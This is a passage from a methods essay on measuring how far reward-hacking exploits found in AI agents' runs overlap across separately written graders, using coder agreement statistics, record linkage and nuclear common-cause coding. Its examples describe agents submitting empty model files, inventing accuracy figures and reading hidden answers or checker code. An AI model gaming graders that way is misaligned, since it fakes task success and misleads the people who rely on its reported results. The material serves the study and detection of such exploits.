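| Entity overlap | 418 | 96.7% | 0.887 | 97% |
| Near-duplicates | 420 | 97.6% | 0.941 | 98% |
| No signal | 420 | 86.4% | 0.521 | 43% |
| All | 1,258 | 93.6% | 0.872 | 90% |

On two of the tasks, the judges agreed far more than usability evaluators do, even when agreement is measured the same way. They had a lot of help, because their instructions named the planted shortcut for each task and they could see the score on the hidden test, where the shortcut no longer worked. The no-signal task was harder because a score slightly above 50% could be luck, and the judges allowed for different amounts of luck. Claude flagged 49 runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 88, including 41 that Claude also flagged. The share of identical verdicts still looks high because most runs were flagged by neither judge.

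Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with 31 human labels, mostly for runs chosen because they were difficult. After unclear cases were removed, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 cases and matched the human label in 18 of them. In the other five, the person disagreed with both judges, so agreement between models does not prove that they are right. Because the selection favored difficult runs, these figures understate accuracy on ordinary ones.

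Judges agreed much less in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to repair faults in running software. Four models gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Runs that scored below 0.3 counted as honest, those that scored at least 0.85 as exploits, and the rest as suspicious. Because of safety refusals, only 2,272 of the 3,000 runs had scores from all four judges. Pairs of judges chose the same category for 44.4% to 89.3% of these runs, and kappa ranged from 0.121 to 0.670. Claude Opus 5 rated 15.0% of the runs as suspicious or worse, and GPT-6 Astra rated 68.3% that way.

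Much of this disagreement was about strictness. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra chose the same category for only 51.0% of runs, with a kappa of 0.204. Yet the rank correlation between their scores, which would be 1 if they put the runs in the same order, was 0.854, the highest of any pair. They largely agreed about which runs looked worse, but differed on how bad a run had to look before it counted as suspicious. Changing one judge's cut-off could remove much of that disagreement, but it would not have reconciled Hornbæk and Frøkjær's matchers.

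The human checks in *Incident-Arena* are too limited to show which judge was most accurate. Fu and colleagues mention calibrating part of their process on human judgement, but they don't report how well the judges agreed with people. They acknowledge that the judges agreed poorly in some cases and that runs reviewed by people need further study.

### Why this does not show agreement on matches

Two judges can agree that a run is a hack for different reasons. In the no-signal task, one judge might think that the agent copied the test labels, and the other that it tried so many models that one fitted the labels by luck. They would then match the run with different exploits elsewhere. In a further stage of *BAITBENCH*, judges sorted the hacks into nine families of mechanism, including "leaking benchmark data" and "overfitting to repeated exposure". Prasad and colleagues report agreement only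 for the verdicts, not for these families.

Two coders can agree perfectly on which runs are hacks and still agree no more often than chance on which hacks are the same. Suppose both coders label ten runs as hacks. One groups them by the check that failed, which puts runs 1 to 5 in one group and runs 6 to 10 in another. The other groups them by what the agent did, which happens to separate the odd-numbered runs from the even-numbered ones. Each coder has matched 20 of the 45 possible pairs, but only 8 pairs were matched by both. If each had chosen 20 pairs at random, we would expect them to share about 9.

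It is easier to tell that two agents used the same shortcut when researchers planted the loophole. For example, any two agents that exploited the entity-overlap task used the same shortcut, because the researchers put it there. Coders who compare separately written graders have to work out the loopholes themselves, and the *BAITBENCH* figures don't measure whether they would reach the same explanation.

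The rate of agreement across all possible pairs of exploits would also be misleading, because most pairs obviously don't match. A coder who never reported a match between the bug reports in *PROBE* would have agreed with the experts on 99.6% of the pairs. Any-two agreement on the matches would be zero, which describes that coder's work much better.

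## How can the coding be made reliable?

Coders who choose their own criteria will disagree, so most of the work comes before they compare any exploits. Recent studies of how AI agents fail have tried nearly every step described here, but they sorted failures into categories. Matching exploits across separately written graders is probably harder, so coders will likely agree less often than those studies report.

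### Fix the matching level first

The researcher writes down the matching level, the overlap formula and the rule for exploits with several labels before anyone calculates an overlap. Each choice can change the result, and a researcher who already knows which one gives the expected answer can easily find reasons to prefer it. In the example with 12 behaviours, merging two of them raised the overlap from 40% to 75%. A pilot on exploits of other graders can show whether the rules are workable without revealing anything about the graders under study.

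### Decide where one exploit ends and the next begins

Coders can compare labels only if they have labelled the same things. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run on the model-training task, one coder might record a single exploit, another might count the invented figures and the empty file as two, and another might also count reading the checker's code.

Qualitative researchers call this problem unitizing. In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (2013), Campbell, Quincy and colleagues describe how it arose when two of them coded interviews about economic policy. Both would give a passage the same code, but one marked a single paragraph and the other included the two or three paragraphs before it. Fixed units such as sentences or pages didn't help, because an answer could run from a few sentences to several paragraphs. Because the lead researcher knew the subject better, he marked and coded the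 passages himself, then deleted the codes and gave the marked text to his assistant to code. The paper quotes Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, who held that unitizing depends on an analyst's ability to see "meaningful conceptual breaks".

If the text is already marked, the second coder also knows there is something to find, which can inflate agreement. Campbell and colleagues doubted that this mattered in their case, since they had mostly disagreed about the length of passages. It probably matters more with exploits, because coders may disagree about whether a run contains a second exploit. It would be safer for two people to independently divide the runs in a sample into exploits and compare the results before anyone assigns codes.

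To compare the sections they marked, coders need a rule for when two sections count as the same. *BenchTrace* (2026) counts failures marked by two coders as a match if the steps they share make up at least half of all the steps that either coder marked. If one coder marks steps 10 to 19 and the other marks 13 to 22, they share 7 of 13 steps, so the sections match. If the other coder marks 14 to 23 instead, they share only 6 of 14, so the sections don't match.

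Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, used a language model to divide GitHub reports into steps with one fault each. They did not give the model their list of failure types, so it could not divide the reports to suit the list. People then checked the boundaries between steps. The 467 reports that contained usable failures gave 3,654 candidate steps, of which 1,196 qualified as failures.

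A workable rule is to count two actions as separate exploits if each could earn undeserved reward without the other. By that rule, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run contains two exploits: the invented figures and the empty file. Reading the checker's code made them easier to find but earned no reward by itself.

### Record every exploit on the same form

Coders should compare descriptions that contain the same kinds of information. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* developed ten guidelines for describing usability problems by consulting practitioners. They include giving the cause, the user's actions, supporting data and a solution. A similar form for exploits needs five fields:

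| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The task asks for a trained model file |
| Action | The agent saves an empty file under the required name |
| Reward earned | The submission passes |
| Suspected loophole | The grader never opens the file |
| Smallest correction | Load the file, and reject the submission if it doesn't load |

The log records the trigger, action and reward, so each of these entries should cite the lines that support it. The loophole and the correction are somebody's explanation, and a coder should be free to reject them. Asking for a correction also discourages vague explanations such as "weak verification", which could describe nearly any loophole but doesn't identify what to change.

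The person who found an exploit may not be the best person to describe it. In the same usability study, 44 evaluators watched one recorded session, and judges graded their reports against six of the guidelines. The grades did not correlate with the share of problems each evaluator found.

### Write rules for joining and splitting

The codebook Campbell and colleagues used gave each code a name, a rule for what to include or exclude and, where necessary, an example. Li and colleagues added rules for changing the list of codes. They merged two labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signs or remedy.

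For loopholes, the main rule can be that two entries are the same if enforcing one stated requirement of the task would remove both. Coders will still interpret that rule differently, so the codebook should include borderline pairs that the researcher has already decided:

| Pair of loopholes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One grader never opens the model file; another loads the model but never runs it | Different | "The file must load" and "the model must make predictions" are separate requirements |
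| The agent can read the answers in a metadata file; the agent can read them in the version history | Same | Both graders fail to keep the answers from the agent |
| One judge accepts a lone brace; another accepts "Thought process:" | Same | A rule that every submission must contain an answer would exclude both |

Another researcher could reasonably decide some of these pairs differently. For the coding to be reliable, every coder needs to work from the same decisions.

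The codebook also needs examples of behavior that doesn't count as an exploit. Thaman's rules allow an agent to list the contents of a folder, as long as it doesn't open protected files or the grader's metadata. All three false alarms in his hand check were borderline cases in which the agent had listed a folder without using the metadata in it.

A pilot shows where the coding rules are unclear. In Li and colleagues' pilot, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of the finer categories. After the team revised the rules, a second person coded 150 GitHub failures and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels, and kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. The comparison was not controlled, so the revised rules may not explain all of the improvement.

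It helps to calculate agreement for each category. Three people coded 536 failures for *Repair or Resample?* (2026), and the category for repeated or stalled progress had the lowest kappa, 0.374. It also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the researchers added in the final annotations. They responded by writing an explicit rule for that category.

Coders will probably agree more about behaviours than about loopholes, because they tend to agree more about what they can observe directly. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters chose the same cause for 29 of 30 failures, which the paper attributes to categories defined by concrete behaviours. The three engineers who checked the reward hacks in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* had a kappa of 0.82, but they rejected more of the examples in subjective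 categories, such as "complexity gaming".

Coders agree more about broad categories than fine ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Jaccard index between annotators was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones. Merging categories that coders confuse may therefore raise agreement. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) partly automates such changes. Four language models label a sample of runs, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the program proposes merging, adding or relabelling categories and tries again.

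Merging categories to improve agreement between coders is risky in a study of overlap, because it also tends to make the graders look more alike. If coders confuse two loopholes that need different corrections, rewriting the definitions and accepting a lower kappa is better than merging the categories.

### Hide the graders and code independently

Coders shouldn't know which grader an exploit came from. A coder who expects two engineers from the same company to make the same mistakes may accept a doubtful match between their graders and reject an equally doubtful one elsewhere. The researcher can remove the names of graders, authors and files, shuffle the forms, and mix pairs from the same grader with pairs from different ones. Coders who match exploits by loophole need to know what each check tested, but they can read a plain description instead of the code, whose style might identify its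 author. The researcher can test whether the sources were hidden by asking the coders afterwards to guess where each exploit came from.

At least two people should then code the exploits without seeing each other's answers. Reviewing someone else's labels is not a substitute, because the reviewers might have chosen different labels on their own. For part of *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), one annotator produced labels with the help of software, and two reviewers accepted or rejected each one. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of 180 failure labels, but this shows only that they judged the proposed labels similarly. For another part of the study, two authors independently coded all 154 failed runs and gave identical sets of codes to 93.5% of them, which is better evidence that the codebook works.

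### Judge pairs or assign exploits to a catalogue

Coders can compare exploits two at a time or assign each one to an entry in a catalogue. Judging pairs doesn't require a catalogue, so it suits the start of a study, when nobody knows what the loopholes are. Using a catalogue takes far fewer judgements, but coders may put an exploit under an entry that doesn't fit. The catalogue should therefore include an entry for "none of these". A sensible compromise is to judge pairs in a pilot, build the catalogue from the results, and later check some pairs of exploits that coders have put under the same entry.

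Pair judgements can also contradict one another. Suppose a coder compares three exploits:

- Exploit P gets an empty model file past grader A, which never opens it.
- Exploit Q gets an untrained model past grader B, which loads the model but never runs it.
- Exploit R gets invented accuracy figures past grader B, which never recomputes them.

The coder matches P with Q because neither grader tests whether the model works, and Q with R because running the model on test data would expose both. But P and R don't match, since an empty file and a false figure seem to have nothing in common. The researcher can't count loopholes until this is resolved, and each way of resolving it gives a different result:

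| Repair | Groups | Loopholes | Overlap of A and B (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join everything connected by a match | {P, Q, R} | 1 | 100% |
| Reject the match of Q and R | {P, Q}, {R} | 2 | 50% |
| Reject the match of P and Q | {P}, {Q, R} | 2 | 0% |
| Reject both matches | {P}, {Q}, {R} | 3 | 0% |

Joining everything automatically would favour high overlap. It is better to return all three exploits to the coder and ask which requirement each match relies on, since contradictions like this one usually mean the coder used a different requirement for each match. The codebook's borderline pairs would settle whether P and Q match, because they list never opening a file and never running a model as different loopholes.

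Assigning each exploit to one entry in a catalogue prevents such contradictions, but coders have to read the exploits themselves, because converting labels from an older catalogue is less reliable. Li and colleagues compared their 65 failure types with the 14 in MAST, an earlier taxonomy of failures in systems with several AI agents. For 50 sampled failures, they judged whether MAST could express each one, first by looking up its type in a conversion table and then by reading the failure itself. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50. This is little evidence against MAST itself, because a good taxonomy can still convert badly into another one. MAST's human coders reported a kappa of 0.88, according to *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

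### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Suppose two coders judge all 190 pairs of 20 exploits. The first marks 12 pairs as the same failure, the second marks 14, and both mark 8 of the same pairs.

| | Second coder: same | Second coder: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: same | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First coder: different | 6 | 172 | 178 |
| Total | 14 | 176 | 190 |

They agree on 8 + 172 = 180 pairs, so their raw agreement, pₒ, is 180/190 = 94.7%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is what they would reach if each kept the same totals but chose the pairs at random:

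pₑ = (12/190) × (14/190) + (178/190) × (176/190) = 87.2%

Cohen's kappa combines the two figures in the same way as error consistency:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.947 − 0.872) / (1 − 0.872) = 0.59

0.59 is "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale that Lewis and Sauro give. Agreement on "same" pairs is 2 × 8 / (12 + 14) = 61.5%, and any-two agreement is 8/18 = 44%.

Raw agreement is misleading here, as it is with the bug reports in *PROBE*, because most pairs obviously don't match. Adding ten exploits that match nothing would raise the two coders' raw agreement from 94.7% to 97.7%, but kappa would rise only from 0.59 to 0.60, and agreement on "same" pairs would stay at 61.5%.

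Real studies show the same pattern. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, two reviewers agreed on 97.4% of 500 diagrams showing how faults had spread, but kappa was only 0.59. Their acceptance rates imply that one rejected 16 diagrams and the other 17, and that both rejected the same 10. Overall agreement was high because both reviewers accepted most of the diagrams, but they agreed much less about which ones to reject.

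Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the matches are. If the two coders had marked 94 and 96 pairs as the same, with 90 in common, they would still have disagreed on ten pairs, but kappa would have been 0.89. When nearly all the judgements fall in one category, kappa can be very low despite few disagreements. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case with raw agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.20, and recommends reading several measures together. For pairs of exploits, it is most useful to publish the full table of four counts, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

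The 190 judgements are also not independent. Suppose the first coder's matches form the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}, and the second coder's form {1, 2, 3, 4, 7}, {5, 6}, {8, 9}, {11, 12} and {13, 14}. These groups produce the counts in the table. Exploit 7 causes six of the ten disagreements, because moving it from one group to another removes two matches and adds four. A confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent will therefore be too narrow.

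If the same two coders had used a catalogue with an entry for each loophole, they would have agreed on 16 of the 20 exploits, and kappa would have been 0.78 instead of 0.59. The groups are identical in both cases, so a kappa for pairs and a kappa for catalogue entries shouldn't be held to the same standard.

### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

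Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, and Dₑ is the share expected if all the coders' labels were pooled and paired at random. In the example, the pool contains 26 "same" and 354 "different" labels, so two labels drawn at random differ 12.8% of the time. The coders disagreed on 5.3% of pairs, which makes alpha 1 − 5.3/12.8 = 0.59, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, also found nearly equal values for ChatGPT, a kappa of 0.744 and an alpha of 0.746.

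Alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders or when each coder judges only some of the pairs, which is likely in a large study. If coders may answer "same", "nested" or "different", alpha also lets the researcher count a disagreement between "same" and "nested" as smaller than one between "same" and "different".

Alpha also penalises coders who differ in strictness. Suppose one coder marks 10 of the 190 pairs as the same, and the other marks those 10 and 30 more. Kappa is 0.34 and alpha is 0.31. Kappa accepts each coder's own rate of marking pairs as the same, while alpha treats the coders as interchangeable, which is appropriate if anyone should be able to use the codebook.

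Campbell and colleagues decided against alpha, partly because they believed it assumes all codes are equally likely. The formula doesn't require this, and the calculation above used 26 labels of one kind and 354 of the other. They also objected that alpha assumes equally qualified coders, which is a better reason because the lead researcher knew far more about the subject than his assistant.

### Settle disputes, then freeze the codes

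If a transfer test or a repair test can settle a dispute, the researcher should run it before the coders discuss the case, because a more senior coder could sway the discussion.

The interview study by Campbell and colleagues shows why this is a concern. Agreement between its two coders, measured as the number of times both used a code on the same passage divided by the number of times either did, was 54% before they discussed their differences and 96% afterwards. In the disagreements they resolved, the assistant gave way 69% of the time and the lead researcher 31%. The lead researcher's greater knowledge may explain this difference, and both coders believed that deference was not a serious problem, but they acknowledged that it is probably impossible to be sure.

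The two coders reached 96% agreement after discussing their choices, so the figure doesn't show that two new coders would make the same ones. A study should therefore report agreement from before the discussion, as *Repair or Resample?* does by leaving its final labels out of the calculation. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators settled uncertain cases only by unanimous agreement, instead of by majority vote. This lets a lone dissenter be heard but also puts pressure on them to give in, so coders should be allowed to leave a pair unresolved.

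Disputes often lead to new rules, which the coders then have to apply to the exploits they have already coded. Li and colleagues went back over their earlier records after every addition, split or merger. Coders should also measure agreement on exploits that weren't used to write the rules. Campbell and colleagues used a new transcript in each of 11 rounds.

Once the rules stop changing, the researcher freezes the codes, reveals which grader each exploit came from, and only then calculates the overlap. If a new kind of exploit turns up later, the coders can leave the existing codes unchanged and describe it in a separate note, as Campbell and colleagues suggest for new themes. Li and colleagues tested their frozen list on 69 failures from 12 newer papers and kept those results apart from the main data.

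### Language models as coders

Language models can apply a codebook to far more exploits than people can, but they are much less reliable at writing a codebook than at applying one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes an experiment with transcripts from medical education. Using a codebook that people had written, GPT-4o agreed with human coders 96% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 wrote its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones, and 42% were judged unreasonable. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better, but it still seems sensible for people to set the rules and decide the borderline pairs, and for models to apply the rules to the rest.

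A model's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages from teachers. Four of the models coded the messages twice, and kappa between a model's two attempts was at least 0.87. But the average Jaccard index between a model and a person was 0.30, compared with about 0.52 between two people.

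An education researcher compared sets of codes without knowing who or what had produced them, and preferred the human set in 51.5% of the 515 choices between a person and a model, so the models were not necessarily worse. For some codes, the people agreed with one another but the expert usually sided with the models, so agreement between human coders doesn't prove that they are accurate. But the study used only one expert, so it can't show whose reading was right.

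The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, with a Jaccard index between 0.37 and 0.68 for each pair of models. Even when all five models assigned a code, human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time. Two models this similar are therefore a poor replacement for two independent coders. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* used a panel of four models as its second coder and says that this does not replace a human coder.

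High agreement between a person and a model can be misleading. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their main annotator and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the names of GitHub failures, but only 0.65 between that annotator and a second person, who worked from a smaller sample. This may be because the study also used language models to suggest labels, which could have drawn the main annotator towards the model's answers. To avoid this, people should code their share of the exploits before they see any model output.

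Researchers can use a model's stated confidence to choose which cases people should review, but only after testing on the same codebook whether higher confidence goes with higher human agreement. In the study of teachers' messages, human agreement with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 17% for its least confident codes to 83% for its most confident. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement barely changed between confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.9, so a cut-off in that range would have selected cases for review almost arbitrarily.

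## How should doubt about matches enter the result?

Even with a good codebook, coders miss some true matches and make some false ones. These errors seldom cancel out, because two lists of exploits contain far more non-matching pairs than matching ones.

Suppose graders A and B have 10 known exploits each. Pairing each of A's exploits with each of B's gives 100 pairs, of which 3 truly match. A coder recognises 80% of the true matches and wrongly joins 2% of the other pairs. On average, the coder reports 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 true matches and 97 × 0.02 = 1.94 false ones, or 4.34 in all. Nearly half of the reported matches are false, although the coder judges more than 97% of the pairs correctly.

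Statisticians have the same problem in record linkage, finding the records in two databases that belong to the same person. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) measures the accuracy of linkage by recall, the share of true matches that get a link, and precision, the share of links that are true. The coder's recall is 80%, but the precision is 2.4/4.34 = 55%. Precision gets worse as the lists grow. With 30 exploits in each list and 9 true matches, there are 900 pairs, and the same coder would report 7.2 true matches and 17.8 false ones.

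### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows the coder's error rates can correct the total. Let T be the number of pairs, M the number that truly match, s the coder's recall and f the share of non-matching pairs that the coder wrongly joins. The number of reported matches, R, is on average

R = sM + f(T − M) = fT + (s − f)M

and solving for M gives

M = (R − fT) / (s − f)

In the example, M = (4.34 − 100 × 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 3.

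The formula is correct on average, but one study gives only one value of R. If the coder's errors are independent, R has a standard deviation of about 1.5, and dividing by 0.78 gives the corrected count a standard deviation of about 2.0. About one time in ten, the coder would report two matches or fewer, and the corrected count would be zero or negative. The correction is also unstable when s is close to f, because the coder can then barely tell true matches from false ones, and it fails when they are equal.

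The error rates are themselves estimates. The table shows the corrected count for R = 4.34 under different assumptions.

| Share of non-matching pairs wrongly joined | Recall 70% | Recall 80% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Changing f by one percentage point changes the result more than changing recall by ten points, so it makes sense to focus checking on pairs that don't match. Estimating an f of 2% to within one point either way takes about 750 such pairs with known answers. A study that can't check that many can report a table like this one. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* recommends this kind of test, in which researchers recalculate a result over plausible ranges of missed and false matches, including the best and worst cases.

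The formula also assumes that the coder judges each pair separately. If the coder may match each exploit only once, a correct match rules out several false ones, and error rates measured on separate pairs no longer apply. The formula doesn't show which matches are false either, so it can't help a developer decide which loophole to fix.

When a study compares several pairs of graders, the distribution of matching errors matters as well as their frequency, as *Reflections on modern methods* points out for linked health records. Suppose a coder wrongly joins 3% of non-matching pairs when both graders come from the same company and 1% otherwise. With 97 non-matching pairs, this bias alone would add about two matches to the same-company comparison. Missed matches can be uneven too. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* notes that linkage often misses people from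 vulnerable or hard-to-reach groups. Similarly, a coder would probably often miss matches between exploits of reward models, because their descriptions give the coder little to compare.

### Estimating how many exploits remain

Matching errors also affect capture–recapture, the ecologists' method of estimating a population from two catches. Although it can't test whether two graders are independent, a researcher could use it on two separate searches of a single grader, to estimate how many exploits neither search found. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ exploits, with m in common, the estimated total is

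N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and 10 exploits appear in both. The estimated total is 30. The searches found 25 different exploits between them, so about 5 remain unfound. If the coder misses two of the ten matches, the estimated total rises to 37.5. The searches now appear to have found 27 different exploits, so 10 or 11 seem to remain, about twice the estimate from the correct matches.

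False matches have the opposite effect. The coder from the earlier example would find 8 of the 10 true matches and add 5.8 false ones from the other 290 pairs. If the researcher counts each reported match as one shared exploit, the estimated total is 21.7 exploits, of which 21.2 have been found. The developer would conclude that almost none were left to find.

Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, measured both effects in a simulation. He generated a population of 1,000 and two incomplete lists of its members, then introduced errors into the links between the lists. To correct the estimate, he simulated a careful check of 10% or 20% of the first list, used it to estimate the number of missed and false links, and adjusted m:

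N = n₁ × n₂ / (m + missed links − false links)

The table gives his results for lists that cover 80% and 70% of the population. All figures except the error rates are percentages of the true total. With perfect links, the standard error was 1.03%.

| Missed links | False links | Bias, uncorrected | Standard error, uncorrected | Standard error, corrected with a 20% check | Standard error, corrected with a 10% check |
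|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.24% | 1.32% | 1.96% | 2.66% |
| 5% | 2% | 4.50% | 1.53% | 2.24% | 3.18% |
| 5% | 8% | 2.21% | 1.60% | 2.60% | 3.70% |

The correction removed nearly all the bias but made the estimates more variable. With 5% missed links and 2% false ones, it is worthwhile because the typical error, which combines bias and standard error, falls from 4.8% to 3.2% even with the smaller check. In the first row, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and correcting them raises the typical error from 1.3% to at least 2.0%. A researcher would have to check some of the links to know that the errors cancel.

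These biases are small partly because Račinskij's false-link rate is the share of records with no true match that get a false one, not the share of pairs wrongly joined. A coder who wrongly joins 2% of pairs and compares an unmatched exploit with 10 others has an 18% chance of giving it at least one false match.

His lists also had a large overlap, with 56% of the population in the table appearing on both. His variance formula divides the standard error from doubt about the links by this share, so a standard error of one link becomes a standard error of about 2 members of the population. If two searches each found 30% of a grader's exploits, the overlap would be about 9%, and a standard error of one match would become a standard error of about 11 exploits.

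Even with perfect matching, two searches will tend to find the same exploits, because some are much easier to find than others. This overlap raises m and makes the estimated total too low.

### Finding errors without checking every match

Checking matches by hand takes a lot of work. Dasylva and colleagues instead estimate the error rates from the number of links each record receives. Suppose software compares thousands of runs with a catalogue of loopholes, and each run has exactly one correct entry. If a run gets no link, the software has missed a match, and if it gets three, at least two are false.

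Let p be the probability that the software links a run to its correct entry, and λ the average number of false links per run. If both are the same for every run and the false links follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), then

mean number of links = p + λ

variance of the number of links = p(1 − p) + λ

Subtracting the variance from the mean leaves p². For example, if the number of links per run has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.36, then p is √0.64 = 0.8 and λ is 0.2. This gives 80% for both recall and precision without anyone having to check a link.

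This simple version can give biased answers when some records attract more false links than others, as records of people with common names do and vaguely described exploits would. Dasylva and colleagues therefore allow for several classes of record, each with its own p and λ, and they extend the method to two incomplete lists. The method needs large collections, since the variance among ten exploits would be too noisy, and it doesn't work if the software allows each run only one link.

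### How nuclear engineers code a doubtful common cause

Error rates describe a coder's work as a whole, but sometimes the coder knows which matches are doubtful. Engineers at nuclear plants have long had a way to record such doubt. Plants install several pumps or valves where one would do, for the same reason that developers use several graders. If two fail, engineers want to know whether the failures had a common cause. Countries have pooled their records of such events since 1998 through the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). Its current term runs to the end of 2026, according to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction* (2023).

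The project's coding guidelines, published by the OECD NEA (2021), the nuclear agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, acknowledge that reports often don't say whether failures had the same cause. Analysts therefore give each event a "shared cause factor". The guidelines list the equivalent number used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for each code:

| Code | Number | Example |
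|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Three valves have similar internal damage from the same steam oscillations |
| Medium | 0.5 | One valve is worn and another misaligned, but the maintenance instructions for both were inadequate |
| Low | 0.1 | One pump has a loose fitting and another lacks a part, and poor training might explain both |
| No | 0 | The causes are clearly different |

Analysts also code how badly each component failed, with 1 for complete failure, 0.5 for degraded performance, 0.1 for an early sign of trouble and 0 for a working component. Another factor covers how close in time the failures were.

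The American approach combines these codes into an impact vector, which lists the average number of events in which no component, one component, two components and so on failed, given the analyst's doubts. The standard manual for this approach is *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007).

Take two pumps, one that failed completely (1) and one that was degraded (0.5), with a shared cause factor of 0.5. Assume that the failures happened close together, so the time factor is 1. If the cause was shared, there was one event, with a 50% chance that one pump failed and a 50% chance that both did. If the causes were separate, there were two events, one for each pump. Each possibility gets a weight of 0.5:

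| | Weight | No pump fails | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared event | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate event, first pump | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate event, second pump | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Impact vector | | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The entries add up to 1.5 because the analyst considers one event and two events equally likely. The analyst never has to choose between them, and the estimated rate of common-cause failures reflects the doubt.

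### Applying the vector to exploits

Suppose graders A and B both accepted an empty model file. A never opens the file. B may have the same loophole, or it may have crashed and counted the crash as a pass. B's code no longer exists, so neither explanation can be tested. A coder who finds them equally likely gives the pair a shared cause factor of 0.5. Both graders definitely failed, so the impact vector is 0 for no failure, 1.0 for unshared loopholes (two loopholes, each weighted by 0.5) and 0.5 for shared ones. On average, the pair counts as 1.5 loopholes.

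Now suppose A has six loopholes and B has five. Two are definitely shared, the pair above has a weight of 0.5, and another pair has a weight of 0.1. The expected number of shared loopholes is 2.6. If the two doubts are unrelated, the possible results are:

| Shared loopholes | Probability | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 3/8 = 38% |
| 4 | 5% | 4/7 = 57% |

The table is more informative than the average index of 32%, because no possible set of matches gives 32%. If both doubts depend on the same question, such as how broadly to word a requirement, the coder should settle them together instead of multiplying the probabilities.

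The weights 0.5 and 0.1 are conventions. A researcher can test them on pairs that a later experiment settles. If 0.5 is right, about half of the pairs coded 0.5 should turn out to match. Researchers shouldn't both correct for the coder's error rates and weight the same doubtful pairs, because that would count the same doubt twice.

Some of the nuclear rules would bias a study of graders. If a report contains no information about causes, analysts use "High" unless other evidence points to different causes. This is cautious for a safety database, but a study of graders would be counting missing information as overlap. It would be better to calculate the result twice, once with such pairs matched and once with them unmatched. The nuclear database also rarely includes events coded "No", so nobody can use it alone to work out how often failures of similar components are unrelated.

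The guidelines distinguish the root cause, which is why each component failed, from the coupling factor, which is what exposed several components to that cause, such as the same design, maintenance staff or room. This distinction is worth copying for graders. The root cause is the loophole, and the coupling factor might be a shared task description, borrowed code or the use of the same language model to write the graders. Recording both would show when two pairs of graders share the same loophole for different reasons.

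Recording a single cause can also be too simple. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that event reports may give the immediate cause of a failure instead of the root cause, and that analysts have trouble identifying all the conditions behind it. It lists allowing several causes, each with a weight, as one possible solution. Coders of exploits could do this too, but they should separate how much a loophole contributed from how likely it is that the exploit used it. Otherwise, a weight of 0.5 on each of two loopholes could mean that the exploit certainly used both, or that it used one and the coder doesn't know which.

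### Inputs, authors and tasks

Even if every match is certain, many coincident failures can come from a single mistake, as with the 419 that the circle error caused in the 2026 programs. Treating the million inputs as the sample gives a 95% interval of about 379 to 459, which precisely estimates how often those particular programs would fail together on similar inputs. It doesn't estimate how often a new set of programs would share a mistake, because the 419 failures are only one example of a shared mistake.

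The usual way to calculate an interval for such data is to draw thousands of new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result for each. The interval then shows how the result might change with other inputs, authors or tasks, depending on which of these is drawn.

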